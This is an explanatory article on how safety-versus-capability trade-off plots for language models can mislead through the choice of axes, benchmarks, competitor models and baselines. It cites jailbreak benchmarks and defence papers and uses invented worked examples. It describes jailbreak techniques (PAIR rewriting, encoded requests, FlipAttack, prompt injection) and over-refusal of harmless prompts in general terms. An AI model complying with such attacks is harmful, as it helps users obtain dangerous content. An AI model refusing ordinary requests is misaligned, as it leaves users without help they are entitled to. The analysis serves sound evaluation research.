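# How plots of AI safety against capability can mislead through the choice of axes and models

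## What a plot of safety against capability shows

A trade-off plot is a chart with one point per AI model, showing a safety score on one axis and a capability score, or sometimes a helpfulness score, on the other. Developers publish these plots when they release a model, and researchers do so when they propose a training method, usually to argue that a model is safer without being less capable or that it offers the best balance on the market. Outside testers publish them too. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which includes one chart of the index against the company's intelligence score and another of plain refusal rates against the same score.

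Safety and capability get separate axes because they can conflict. A model that refuses more requests will catch more of the dangerous ones, but it will probably also refuse some harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Safety training can also weaken skills unrelated to safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, notes that studies of this loss measured different aspects of it, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that the loss is unavoidable. Plotting both is a sensible way to do that.

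### Where the two numbers come from

The capability score comes from a benchmark, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a curated selection of questions and answers. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), the tester produces the score by selecting questions, scoring each answer, and aggregating the results. If right answers count as 1 and wrong answers as 0, the mean over all the questions is the model's accuracy. A model that answers 840 of 1,000 questions correctly has an accuracy of 84%.

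Many plots use a composite of several benchmarks instead. For the October 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) combined nine evaluations, weighting knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) derived the weights statistically from the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks. They scored each model along the single direction in which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation. However the weights are set, the composite score summarises performance on particular questions. *Quantifying construct validity* points out that researchers mostly report it as though it were the ability itself.

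The most common measure on the safety axis is probably the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks "judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviors". If 20 of 200 attacks succeed, the rate is 10%. The tester starts with a set of harmful requests and often disguises them with a jailbreak, such as putting a request into code or adding a line that tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure". The tester then sends the requests to the model under some configuration (a system prompt, a randomness setting, a maximum length), and a judge decides for each response whether the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a simple program that looks for certain words, or another language model.

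Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking models, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. In reports from November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Lower is safer, so on a plot of the raw rate against capability, the best corner is the one with a low rate and a high capability score. Some researchers flip the rate so that higher is better on both axes. Ren and colleagues did this by counting failed attacks, so a 10% success rate becomes a 90% failure rate.

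All of these scores cover less than the word "safety" suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that in most jailbreaking studies, safety means refusing harmful requests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it deals with harm that depends on context. If those are separate qualities, a single safety axis can't fully represent them, and two models at the same height on the plot may be safe in different ways.

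### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Model X dominates model Y if X is at least as good as Y on both axes and better on at least one. If A is the attack success rate and K is the capability score, this means that A(X) ≤ A(Y) and K(X) ≥ K(Y), with at least one inequality strict. The Pareto frontier is the set of plotted models that no other plotted model dominates.

Dominance is useful because it lets people choose between two models without agreeing on how to weigh safety against capability. If X dominates Y, a person who cares only about the two plotted scores has no reason to choose Y, however much weight that person gives to safety. If two frontier models have different scores, one is safer and the other is more capable, so the choice depends on the weights. A model's place on the frontier therefore shows only that no other model on the chart dominates it.

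In an invented example, five models each have an attack success rate, measured with one try per request, and scores on three capability benchmarks, K1, K2 and K3. M is the favoured model, whose merit the plot is meant to show. The figures are assumed to have no sampling error.

| Model (invented) | Attack success rate, % (lower is safer) | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
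| Q | 4 | 80 | 72 | 55 |
| R | 8 | 88 | 80 | 70 |
| S | 20 | 90 | 92 | 78 |
| M | 10 | 84 | 86 | 60 |

Suppose the maker of the plot puts K1 on the capability axis. From P to Q to R to S, the attack success rate rises from 2 to 20 and the K1 score rises from 70 to 90. Each model in this sequence is more capable but less safe than the one before it, so none of the four dominates another. M is more capable but less safe than P and Q, and safer but less capable than S. R dominates M because it has both a lower attack success rate (8 against 10) and a higher K1 score (88 against 84). The frontier of the K1 plot is therefore P, Q, R and S, and M lies inside it.

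### What people claim from such plots

The most basic claim is that the favoured model, M, is on the frontier. This requires M to beat each of the other plotted models on at least one axis, or tie with it on both. Readers can check this by comparing M with each other point on the chart. In the K1 plot, M fails the comparison with R.

Showing that M is on the frontier is not enough to support a broader claim such as "M offers the best trade-off available". Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptions from evaluative claims. If one jailbreak succeeds in 65% of attempts on a system and another in 40%, saying that the first rate is higher is a description. Saying that the first jailbreak is *superior* is an evaluative claim, and to support it, the two percentages have to accurately measure quantities that it makes sense to compare. In their medical parallel, nobody would accept a comparison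 of three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. For a trade-off plot, "no plotted model dominates M on these scores" is a description. To support "best trade-off available", the plot also has to include the models a user could actually choose, and the scores have to measure what the axis labels say they measure.

A bolder claim is that a new model moves the frontier outward, as OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) said of the company's o1 models on a plot of jailbreak resistance against over-refusal. Checking this claim requires a frontier drawn from earlier models. The claim also has a weak and a strong sense, and writers seldom specify which they mean. Suppose a new model on the K1 plot has an attack success rate of 6 and a score of 85. It lands between Q and R, and neither dominates it. The frontier has moved in the weak sense, because the new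 model reaches a combination that no earlier model matched, but P, Q, R and S all remain on it. If the new model had scored 89, it would have dominated R and pushed it off the frontier, which is closer to what most readers will take "moves the frontier" to mean.

Companies also make the narrower claim that a model dominates one named predecessor. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which announced a new kind of safety training, states that GPT-5 Thinking is both safer and more helpful than the earlier o3. That can be true without showing how either model compares with those of other companies.

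The remaining claim is that safety cost no capability, and this one is about a different comparison altogether. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, give a definition of the cost, which the field calls the alignment tax:

alignment tax = general capability score before safety training − general capability score after it

The tax is the difference between one model's scores on the same tests before and after safety training. A plot of finished products from several companies normally contains only the "after" scores, so it doesn't show the tax. A model that scored 95 before safety training and 88 after it has lost 7 points, but it may still dominate every rival on the chart because it started from a stronger base. A weak model may have lost nothing and still be dominated by every other model. Being on the frontier therefore neither implies a zero tax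 nor follows from one.

Sun and colleagues did set up the right comparison. They took one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, applied several kinds of safety training to it, and set each variant's average on four safety datasets beside its average on six general ones. Ordinary safety tuning lowered some general abilities. Their own method, which removes from each training update the part that would disturb a sample of general skills, gave a better trade-off than the standard methods. Since all the variants share a starting point, it is reasonable to put the differences down to the training. (That starting point had already been through instruction tuning, so the tax in question is the tax of the added stages only.)

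The research paper behind OpenAI's announcement shows how much the choice of pair matters. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair the architecture, the training data and the rest of the recipe were the same, and only the safety training differed: one model learned to refuse, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and overall capability. Human reviewers then judged answers to 2,000 real user prompts:

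| Pair | Safety score, new method vs refusal training | Share of comparisons judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.90 vs 0.87 | 53% vs 30% |
| Production | 0.90 vs 0.85 | 56% vs 32% |

The gap between the production models is slightly larger on both measures, but Yuan and colleagues call that pair "not as clean" a test, because a generally better model might have been safer and more helpful under either kind of training. The controlled pair is stronger evidence, and it supports the conclusion that the new method did not reduce helpfulness compared with the old one. It does not quite show that safety training left capability intact, because both models had safety training and there is no score from before it. The reviewers also judged helpfulness on prompts about illicit behaviour, which hardly test mathematics or programming ability.

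### Who gets onto the frontier

Whether a model is on the frontier depends on which other models are plotted, because the frontier is defined only in terms of plotted models. If a sixth model with an attack success rate of 3 and a score of 81 is added to the K1 plot, it dominates Q, which has a rate of 4 and a score of 80. Q then drops off the frontier, although Q itself has not changed.

Removing models from a plot can put a remaining model on the frontier but can never take one off, because a model that nothing dominates in the full set is also undominated in any smaller set. Adding models can only have the opposite effect on those already plotted. A dominated model joins the frontier once every model that dominates it has been removed. On the K1 plot, only one model dominates M, so leaving that model out would put M on the frontier. It is normal to leave models out, since a chart with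 every model on it is hard to read. The chart of index scores in Artificial Analysis' launch article, for example, shows 26 of 56 models.

Barring ties, the safest model and the most capable model on a plot are always on the frontier, however poor their other score is. In the example, P has the lowest attack success rate, at 2. No other model has a rate of 2 or less, so none can dominate P, and P would stay on the frontier even if its K1 score were 5 instead of 70. Similarly, S has the highest K1 score and would stay on the frontier even with an attack success rate of 95. If two models tie for safest, only the more capable one is certain to be on the frontier.

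Under this rule, even a program that refuses every message is on the frontier, with an attack success rate of zero and a capability score of zero, unless another model also has an attack success rate of zero. OpenAI notes that a model can be safe by refusing everything. For the same reason, Artificial Analysis builds its safety index from two parts, refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. A program that always refuses gets credit for only the first part. This corrects the safety score, but the model with the highest index is still on the frontier of a plot of the index against intelligence, even if it is the least intelligent model there. So when a developer announces that its model is the safest on the chart and also on the Pareto frontier, the second claim adds no information.

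The maker of a trade-off plot controls five things, and each can change how the favoured model looks without a single wrong number or any wish to deceive:

- which benchmarks supply the safety score and the capability score;
- which models are in the comparison set;
- how the axes run, where they start, and what lines go through the points;
- which checkpoint, or saved version, stands for each model;
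- the evaluation setting behind each point, such as the prompts, the number of tries and the judge.

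## Choosing the benchmarks for the axes

In the running example, M missed the frontier on the K1 plot because R was both safer and more capable. On K2, M scores 86 and R scores 80, so R no longer dominates M, and M joins the frontier. On K3, M scores 60 and R scores 70, so M misses the frontier again. A developer could therefore publish only the K2 plot, which shows M on the frontier, without publishing anything false.

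All five models are on that frontier, though, so being on it doesn't set any of them apart. Safety gets steadily worse and the K2 score steadily better from P to Q to R to M to S, so no model dominates another. Someone who reads only the words "on the Pareto frontier" can't tell that all five are on it.

### The chance of finding a favourable benchmark

How much a free choice of capability benchmark helps M depends on how many models are safer than M, because only a safer model can dominate it. If the models are ranked from safest to least safe, with no ties, and M has rank r, then M is on the frontier exactly when it outscores all r − 1 safer models on the capability benchmark. In the example, M has rank 4, so it has to outscore P, Q and R, and it does so only on K2.

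Now suppose that results on a benchmark have nothing to do with safety. Each of the r safest models is then equally likely to come top, and M's chance is 1/r. If the maker can pick from k benchmarks that are also unrelated to one another, M fails on all of them with probability (1 − 1/r)^k. So:

chance that at least one benchmark puts M on the frontier = 1 − (1 − 1/r)^k

| M's rank in safety | 1 benchmark | Best of 3 | Best of 10 |
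|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 3rd | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| 5th | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 10th | 10% | 27% | 65% |

A model that is fifth in safety goes from a 20% chance to an 89% chance without changing at all.

Both assumptions are too simple. If more capable models tend to be less safe, most of the models that M has to outscore have low safety scores, so its chance on a single benchmark is better than 1/r. Its chance is worse than 1/r if more capable models tend to be safer.

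The assumption that benchmarks are unrelated is further from the truth. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 67.5% between capability benchmarks, where 100% would be a perfect correlation. If ten benchmarks all rank the models identically, the maker gains nothing from having ten to choose from instead of one, and M's chance stays at 1/r.

An intermediate case can be calculated exactly for a model M that is second in safety. Suppose M's lead over its one safer rival on benchmark j is g + e_j, where g is the same on every benchmark and e_j is specific to benchmark j. If g and all the e_j are drawn independently from one bell curve centred on zero, the correlation between M's leads on any two benchmarks is 50%. M trails its rival on all k benchmarks when every e_j is below −g. Since −g follows the same curve as the e_j, each of these k + 1 values is equally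 likely to be the largest, so the chance that −g is the largest is 1/(k + 1). With ten benchmarks, that is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the benchmarks were unrelated.

Choosing from correlated benchmarks still raises M's chance from 50% to 91%, but this is a smaller gain than the simple formula implies, and it would be smaller still at a correlation of 67.5%. However, Ren and colleagues' models ranged from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen to Mixtral 8x22B, and a large model beats a tiny one on almost everything. Models of similar strength, which are the ones that share a launch plot, probably change places more often from one benchmark to the next.

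This can happen without anyone searching for a favorable benchmark. A team that spent a year improving its model at programming will tend to plot a programming benchmark, and its model will do better on that than on a benchmark chosen at random. Developers can also have good reasons to choose one benchmark over another. Programmers care about programming scores, some older tests no longer distinguish between good models, and rivals may have published results on only a few benchmarks. It is useful to ask the developer how many capability benchmarks it ran and on how many of them its model stays on the frontier. M stays on the frontier on one of the three benchmarks its developer ran.

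### Defences that look cheap on one axis and expensive on another

The choice matters more when the candidate benchmarks measure different things, because safety training can lower a model's score on one and barely change its score on another. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compares training methods that make models resist jailbreaks. It tests each model against six attacks and measures several possible side effects of the training, including changes in general accuracy and compliance. General accuracy is the average score on six tests of reading, common sense and science. Compliance is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Some of those prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and others from XSTest, whose harmless prompts only look dangerous. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives the example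 "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a program.

For Granite-4.1-8B, a small open model, the results were:

| Version of the model | Attack success rate, average of six attacks | General accuracy | Alpaca compliance | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 66.7% | 99.5% | 94% |
| With DeepRefusal | 0.7% | 66.2% | 91.8% | 38% |
| With Coalson and Hong's method | 1.9% | 66.7% | 99.5% | 100% |

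DeepRefusal, an earlier defence, trains the model to refuse even when its main internal signal for refusing is disabled. On a plot of attack success rate against general accuracy, it appears to have almost no downside, since it stops nearly all successful attacks and lowers accuracy by half a point. If XSTest replaces general accuracy on the plot, the same model's score drops by 56 points.

DeepRefusal is on the frontier of both plots because it has the lowest attack success rate of the three versions. But the plots differ in how much capability it appears to lose, and calling it "on the frontier" leaves that out.

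Other models showed the same pattern as Granite. Across the six models that Coalson and Hong tested, DeepRefusal lowered general accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but it lowered XSTest compliance by between 12 and 64 points. On Llama3-8B, a defence called CAT, which trains a model against attacks on its numerical representation of the input, reduced the average attack success rate from 10.9% to 3.0% and raised general accuracy from 61.2% to 62.1%. It also reduced XSTest compliance from 98% to 18%, but a plot of only attack success rate and general accuracy would show the defended model as both safer and more capable than the original.

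One likely reason is how testers run general benchmarks. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored its general benchmarks as plain text completion, outside the chat format in which a model learns to refuse, and notes that such scores are largely insensitive to safety training. A model that has become far too cautious in conversation can still pick the right ending for a sentence.

XSTest has its own bias here, however. Coalson and Hong trained their own method on 200 XSTest prompts and tested on 50 others, so one would expect it to do well on this axis. The small test also makes DeepRefusal's 38% imprecise, since it represents only 19 answers and has a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 52%. The Alpaca column is probably a better guide to everyday use, and there DeepRefusal lost about 8 points, a moderate drop that a plot with only one second axis would have hidden.

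A table in *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can mislead in a different way. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reason about risks before answering, and compared it with seven other reasoning models. Their safety score, "goodness", is 1 minus a grader's rating of how much the response helps with a harmful request from a set called StrongREJECT. The goodness figures below are for requests disguised by PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting the request until another complies. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

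| Model | Goodness under PAIR | XSTest | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-o1 | 0.44 | 27.0% | 79.4% |
| Skywork-o1 | 0.40 | 27.5% | 91.3% |
| OpenO1 | 0.34 | 34.0% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.30 | 26.0% | 91.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.32 | 88.5% | 95.2% |
| OpenO1 with deliberative alignment | 0.38 | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, with deliberative alignment | 0.58 | 78.0% | 91.1% |
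| STAIR | 0.79 | 99.0% | 87.6% |

With XSTest as the second axis, STAIR beats all seven rivals on both axes, so it alone is on the frontier. With GSM8K, it still dominates three of the seven, but the other four are better at mathematics, and three of those four are also on the frontier.

XSTest also contains prompts that really are harmful, and Zhang and colleagues used only those, scoring the share that each model refused. A plot of their StrongREJECT scores against their XSTest scores would therefore have safety on both axes, rather than over-refusal and general skill. A program that refuses everything would get 100% on this version of XSTest and 0% on Coalson and Hong's, so a reader can't tell what a high score means from the benchmark's name alone.

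Zhang and colleagues avoid that mistake. They list XSTest under harmlessness and report the GSM8K results beside it, describing their model's mathematics as comparable to the others'. That seems fair, especially since QwQ, the best at mathematics, is four times as large as their model. The problem would arise if someone took two columns from the table and called one of them capability.

### What stands in for capability

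Capability is a broad term, and plots measure it in at least four ways: tests of knowledge and reasoning, over-refusal, rated helpfulness, and mixtures of these. Each can be the right choice for some claim.

OpenAI's plot for its o1 models has no axis for general capability. One axis is resistance to StrongREJECT jailbreaks and the other is accuracy on the harmless XSTest prompts. These axes match OpenAI's claim of a Pareto improvement "on both under- and overrefusals". But the plot can't support the claim that safety training didn't reduce capability, because it would look the same if the training had made o1 ten points worse at mathematics.

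However, the Granite results show that XSTest can be hard. For a model that has just had refusal training, over-refusal is often a harder test than general knowledge. o1 also reasoned better than GPT-4o, one of the models it was compared with, so a general capability axis would probably have made it look even better.

Rated helpfulness raises a different problem, because the score depends on the rating scale's definition of help. In the automated part of their comparison, Yuan and colleagues rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and averaged it over safe responses only. On this scale, a flat refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and a concrete alternative scores 3. In their controlled pair, the new training raised helpfulness by more than one point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on benign and ambiguous ones. Much of the large gain follows from the scale, because a model that refuses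 a malicious request and offers an alternative always scores higher than one that simply refuses. Whether it is also more useful depends partly on how one defines usefulness.

Averaging helpfulness over only the safe responses also makes the helpfulness score depend on safety. Suppose a model gives 60 full answers rated 4 and 40 flat refusals rated 1. Its helpfulness is (240 + 40)/100 = 2.8. If it then gives unsafe answers to 20 of the prompts it used to refuse, those 20 drop out of the average, and its helpfulness rises to (240 + 20)/80 = 3.25, even though no safe answer has improved. The safety axis would show the change. Yuan and colleagues had a good reason to exclude unsafe responses, since otherwise a model would get credit for helping with a crime. Their new models were about as safe as the old ones or safer, so this effect can't explain much of their result.

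Mixed scores let a gain in one quality pay for a loss in another. Ma and colleagues trained models to write down a decision to comply or refuse before each reply. In the version they call self-verified, the reward depends on whether that decision matches the known nature of the conversation. Their trade-off plot uses this second axis:

helpfulness = ½ × [(100 − over-refusal on XSTest) + 10 × MT-Bench score]

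MT-Bench rates conversations from 1 to 10. On Qwen3-8B, Ma and colleagues point out that the self-verified model lies above and to the right of four rival defences. Their results table allows a reader to recompute the axis and to replace it with compliance on XSTest alone, or on XSB, a second over-refusal benchmark that the formula omits:

| Method on Qwen3-8B | Safety axis | Blended helpfulness | XSTest compliance | XSB compliance |
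|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verified | 86.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 66.4 | 74.0 | 60.6 |
| MTSA | 75.0 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 46.5 |
| MUSE-D | 74.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| X-Boundary | 47.7 | 69.1 | 81.2 | 50.9 |

The self-verified model dominates all four rivals on the blended axis, only MTSA on XSTest, and none of them on XSB. Its advantage in the blend comes from MT-Bench, where it scores 7.36 and the rivals score between 5.69 and 5.99. Most of this advantage probably comes from the instructions that accompany the method, because adding them to the untrained model raised its score from 6.08 to 7.33.

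The formula does not always favour its makers' own method. On Llama3.1-8B it gives the self-verified model 69.1, below all six rival defences, which score between 71.4 and 77.2. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their method leads to over-refusal, but a reader who saw only the Qwen plot would not learn this.

Plots of quality against efficiency have the same weakness. In *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues argued that parameter count, amount of computation and speed can rank the same models differently. For example, a model that reuses its parameters in several layers has fewer parameters but does not need correspondingly less computation to run.

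In *AvalancheBench*, Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how often switching the cost measure changes whether an AI agent that analyses company data is on the frontier. They measured cost in dollars and in tokens weighted by the strength of the model. They compared five systems on three tasks and on an overall average, which gave 20 cases. The two measures agreed in 17 of them, with the system on both frontiers in 8 and on neither in 9. In the other 3, the system was on only one frontier. However, both measures were of cost, whereas general accuracy and over-refusal are different properties.

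### Safety scores that follow capability

Researchers can choose the safety benchmark just as freely. Zhang and colleagues' main table has four safety columns and six general ones, so pairing one of each gives 24 possible plots.

Coalson and Hong's results for Gemma2-9B show that changing the benchmarks can reverse which method looks better. They compare their method with LAT, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity. When the axes are PAIR attack success and XSTest compliance, Coalson and Hong's method is better on both, with 3.0% attack success against LAT's 17.5% and 76% compliance against 74%. When the axes are general accuracy and the success of FlipAttack, which scrambles the word order of a request, LAT is better on both, with 67.2% accuracy against 67.1% and 0.0% attack success against 21.5%. The gaps in compliance and accuracy are trivial (one XSTest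 prompt and a tenth of a point), but the gaps in attack success are not.

Another danger is that the safety benchmark may largely measure capability. Ren and colleagues devised a test for this. Their capability score is the composite with statistically derived weights, known as the first principal component, which they calculated after rescaling every benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1. They then compared the models' order on that score with their order on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

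ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. In the running example, the ranks for safety and K1 differ by 4, 2, 1, 1 and 4 places, so Σd² is 38 and ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. For K2, ρ is −1, so all five models are on that frontier.

At the other extreme, where ρ = 1, the most capable model is also the safest, so it dominates every other model and is alone on the frontier. If the safety benchmark is in fact a capability test, the plot counts the same quality twice. A developer could then move its model's point towards the best corner by training a larger model, without any new safety work. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

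Ren and colleagues found that two benchmarks developers have used to measure alignment with human preferences correlate highly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low, and these correlations are about as high as the average correlation between capability benchmarks. MT-Bench thus behaves much like another capability benchmark, and Ma and colleagues indeed put it on the helpfulness axis.

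Capable models may really be safer, so a high correlation does not prove that the safety gain is false. OpenAI presents o1 as an example of improved capability making a model safer. In its demonstration, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods by shifting every letter 13 places. o1 decodes the message, recognises what the user wants, and refuses, which takes a fairly capable model.

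Specifying the claim mostly resolves the disagreement. Someone choosing a model benefits from a lower risk of harm whatever its cause. A developer who credits safety training for the lower risk also needs to show that the model is safer than others of equal capability. On the plot, that means comparing M with models that have about the same capability score, not with the weakest models.

A model can also look safe because it isn't capable enough to understand an attack. Coalson and Hong tried encoded requests on five small models without added defences. Shifting the letters never worked and Base64 encoding worked at most 1.5% of the time, while deleting the vowels worked up to 9% of the time. The small models probably couldn't read the codes well enough to help. A more capable model might be easier to attack in this way until its developer trained it to recognise the trick.

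Capability also affects how much harm a successful attack does, which a plain success rate doesn't measure. Two models with equal failure rates could therefore differ in how harmful their unsafe answers are. Yuan and colleagues graded the severity of unsafe answers to biology prompts and found moderate or high potential for harm in 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

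The attacks used in a benchmark may favour one kind of model. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi agreed that o1 did much better than its competitors on OpenAI's plot, but noted that the jailbreaks had been designed against models that don't reason about a safety policy. He expected attackers to develop new ones aimed at o1's reasoning. He also stressed that the plot covers only "mundane safety", meaning whether the model follows the company's content rules.

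### One capability score or several

A composite capability score makes it harder to pick a convenient benchmark. In the running example, the average of K1, K2 and K3 is 79.3 for R and 76.7 for M, so R dominates M again. If K1 and K3 are weighted equally, M overtakes R only when K2 has more than 54% of the total weight. A composite also reduces the effect of chance on individual test results. The high correlations between capability benchmarks suggest that a single number captures much of what they share.

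But a composite still depends on which benchmarks go into it, and readers are less likely to examine that choice. Leaving out K3 changes the average to 85 for M and 84 for R, which puts M on the frontier. Statistical weights don't solve this problem, because the first principal component depends on which models and benchmarks go into the calculation. It also favours the differences that are largest among those models, which may not be the ones that matter to a user. In Ren and colleagues' data, it left about 29% of the variation unexplained.

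A composite score cannot show a loss that none of its benchmarks measures. More knowledge tests would not have revealed CAT's refusals on Llama3-8B, and adding XSTest to the average would have revealed them only partly, because good results on other benchmarks could offset them, as MT-Bench did in Ma and colleagues' formula. For a claim about what a model loses through safety training, it is therefore better to measure general capability with a broad composite, fix its benchmarks and weights before the results are known, and report over-refusal separately.

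## Leaving competing models off the plot

A developer that fixes its benchmarks in advance still chooses which competing models to plot alongside its own. In the running example, only R keeps M off the frontier on K1 and K3. If the developer leaves R out and plots P, Q, S and M, then M is on the frontier whichever of the three benchmarks is on the capability axis.

M's dominator count is the number of models that dominate it. If the count covers every relevant model and not only the plotted ones, it is the number of models that must be left off the plot for M to reach the frontier. M's count is 1 on K1, 0 on K2 and 1 on K3. Leaving out one model can easily happen by accident, but if the count were 12, leaving out all twelve would be hard to explain as an attempt to keep the chart tidy.

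If D of 20 competing models dominate M, and a chart shows 10 of the 20 chosen at random, the probability that it omits every model that dominates M is C(20 − D, 10) / C(20, 10), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Models that dominate M | Chance that M is on the frontier of the smaller chart |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 1.6% |

Developers don't choose competing models at random, and a developer who plots the best-known ones will probably include some strong ones. But if the plot includes only a few competitors, M could appear to be on the frontier when a plot of all the models would show that it isn't, without anyone intending this.

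The count can overstate how firmly M is excluded from the frontier when several dominators come from one company. If three versions of the same product dominate M, leaving out that company removes all three. Many omissions are harmless, though. If R dominates T and T dominates M, then R also dominates M, so M stays off the frontier without T as long as R is plotted. Omitting a model that some plotted model dominates never changes the frontier, so a reader checking for missing models only needs to look for ones that no plotted model dominates.

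### How a strong rival goes missing

The maker can leave R out, but a reader who knows the market may notice. Plotting an outdated version instead is harder to spot. Suppose R's developer had earlier released a model with an attack success rate of 12 and a K1 score of 82. If the maker plots that model instead of R, M joins the frontier and also dominates a product of R's developer. Readers who recognise the brand but not the version may think that M beats the current one.

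Most developers sell their models in several sizes, so plotting a competitor's smaller version instead of its large one can have the same effect. But if M is itself small and cheap, the smaller version is the right comparison, because few buyers of M want to know how it compares with the large one.

A plot may also include only one kind of rival. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, includes a plot of defence success against over-refusal for each of three language models, comparing the new method with the undefended model and seven other defences. The new method is best on both axes in all three cases, so it is alone on each frontier. However, all seven rivals are inference-time defences, which act while the model is answering and don't retrain it. *TERM* accordingly claims an advantage only "relative to the compared defenses". Someone able to retrain the model can't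 tell from the plot whether one of the training methods Coalson and Hong compared would do better.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) proposes a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model has to read. The defence adds five specially chosen tokens to the input. The paper plots it alongside rivals that retrain the model and "test-time" rivals that don't, and it lost less usefulness than any of them. Against attacks that a computer optimises, though, the paper calls it only the best test-time defence, which suggests that some retrained model resisted those attacks better. A plot with only test-time rivals would have given readers no hint of this.

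### Simple baselines and tuned rivals

A baseline is a simple method that people could use instead of the new one. It is easy to forget because no company markets it.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, studied what happens to safety when someone fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further on new data. Fine-tuning often makes a model less safe even when the data are harmless, and researchers have proposed many special methods to prevent this. Kim and colleagues suspected that much of the damage came from badly chosen training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, in four ways:

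| Method | Dolly: attack success rate | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: attack success rate | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Replay | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Moving average | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |

Replay mixes safety examples into the new data. Tuning means trying different values for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model), the batch size and a few other settings. The moving average, Kim and colleagues' own method, averages the model's parameters during training so that they stay closer to the original ones.

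A Dolly plot with only the first two methods would put both on the frontier. Replay would seem to reduce attack success by 11 points for a small loss of helpfulness, and readers might conclude that safety here requires giving up some helpfulness. Adding the tuned run would take both methods off the frontier, because it dominates them. On Alpaca, the moving average is the only method on the frontier. The other three each have a dominator count of 1 because only the moving average dominates them, so leaving it out would put all three on the frontier.

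The tuned run does not score best on every measure. Kim and colleagues also tested harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, where the tuned model scored 74.8%, compared with 80.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Tuning takes trial and error, which costs money, and it doesn't always work. *DataRx* (2026) reports that Mistral, initially the least safe of its models, lost a lot of safety even at a low learning rate. Higher rates also generally gave better results on the new task. It seems right to plot a tuned baseline without assuming that it will match the special methods.

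The same problem affects rival methods that do appear on the plot. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two existing defences, SafeInstr and BEA, prevent harmful answers only within a narrow range of learning rates, while its own method tolerates a wider one. That is an advantage for anyone who can't do much tuning, but it also means a plot made at a single learning rate can show SafeInstr and BEA at their worst. Researchers can deal with this by tuning the rivals too and publishing the results of the search, as *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) does.

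Baselines can also come from older work on a different problem. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested a method called dark experience replay (DER), which researchers published in 2020 to stop neural networks from forgetting old tasks. DER stores some old examples together with the original model's outputs, and trains the new model to keep reproducing those outputs. Alssum and colleagues stored safety examples. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on data of which a tenth was harmful, and compared DER with three methods designed for safety. On a programming task the results were:

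| Method | Attack success rate | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| DER | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| SafeInstr | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Lisa | 1.2% | 17.1% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.5% | 18.3% |

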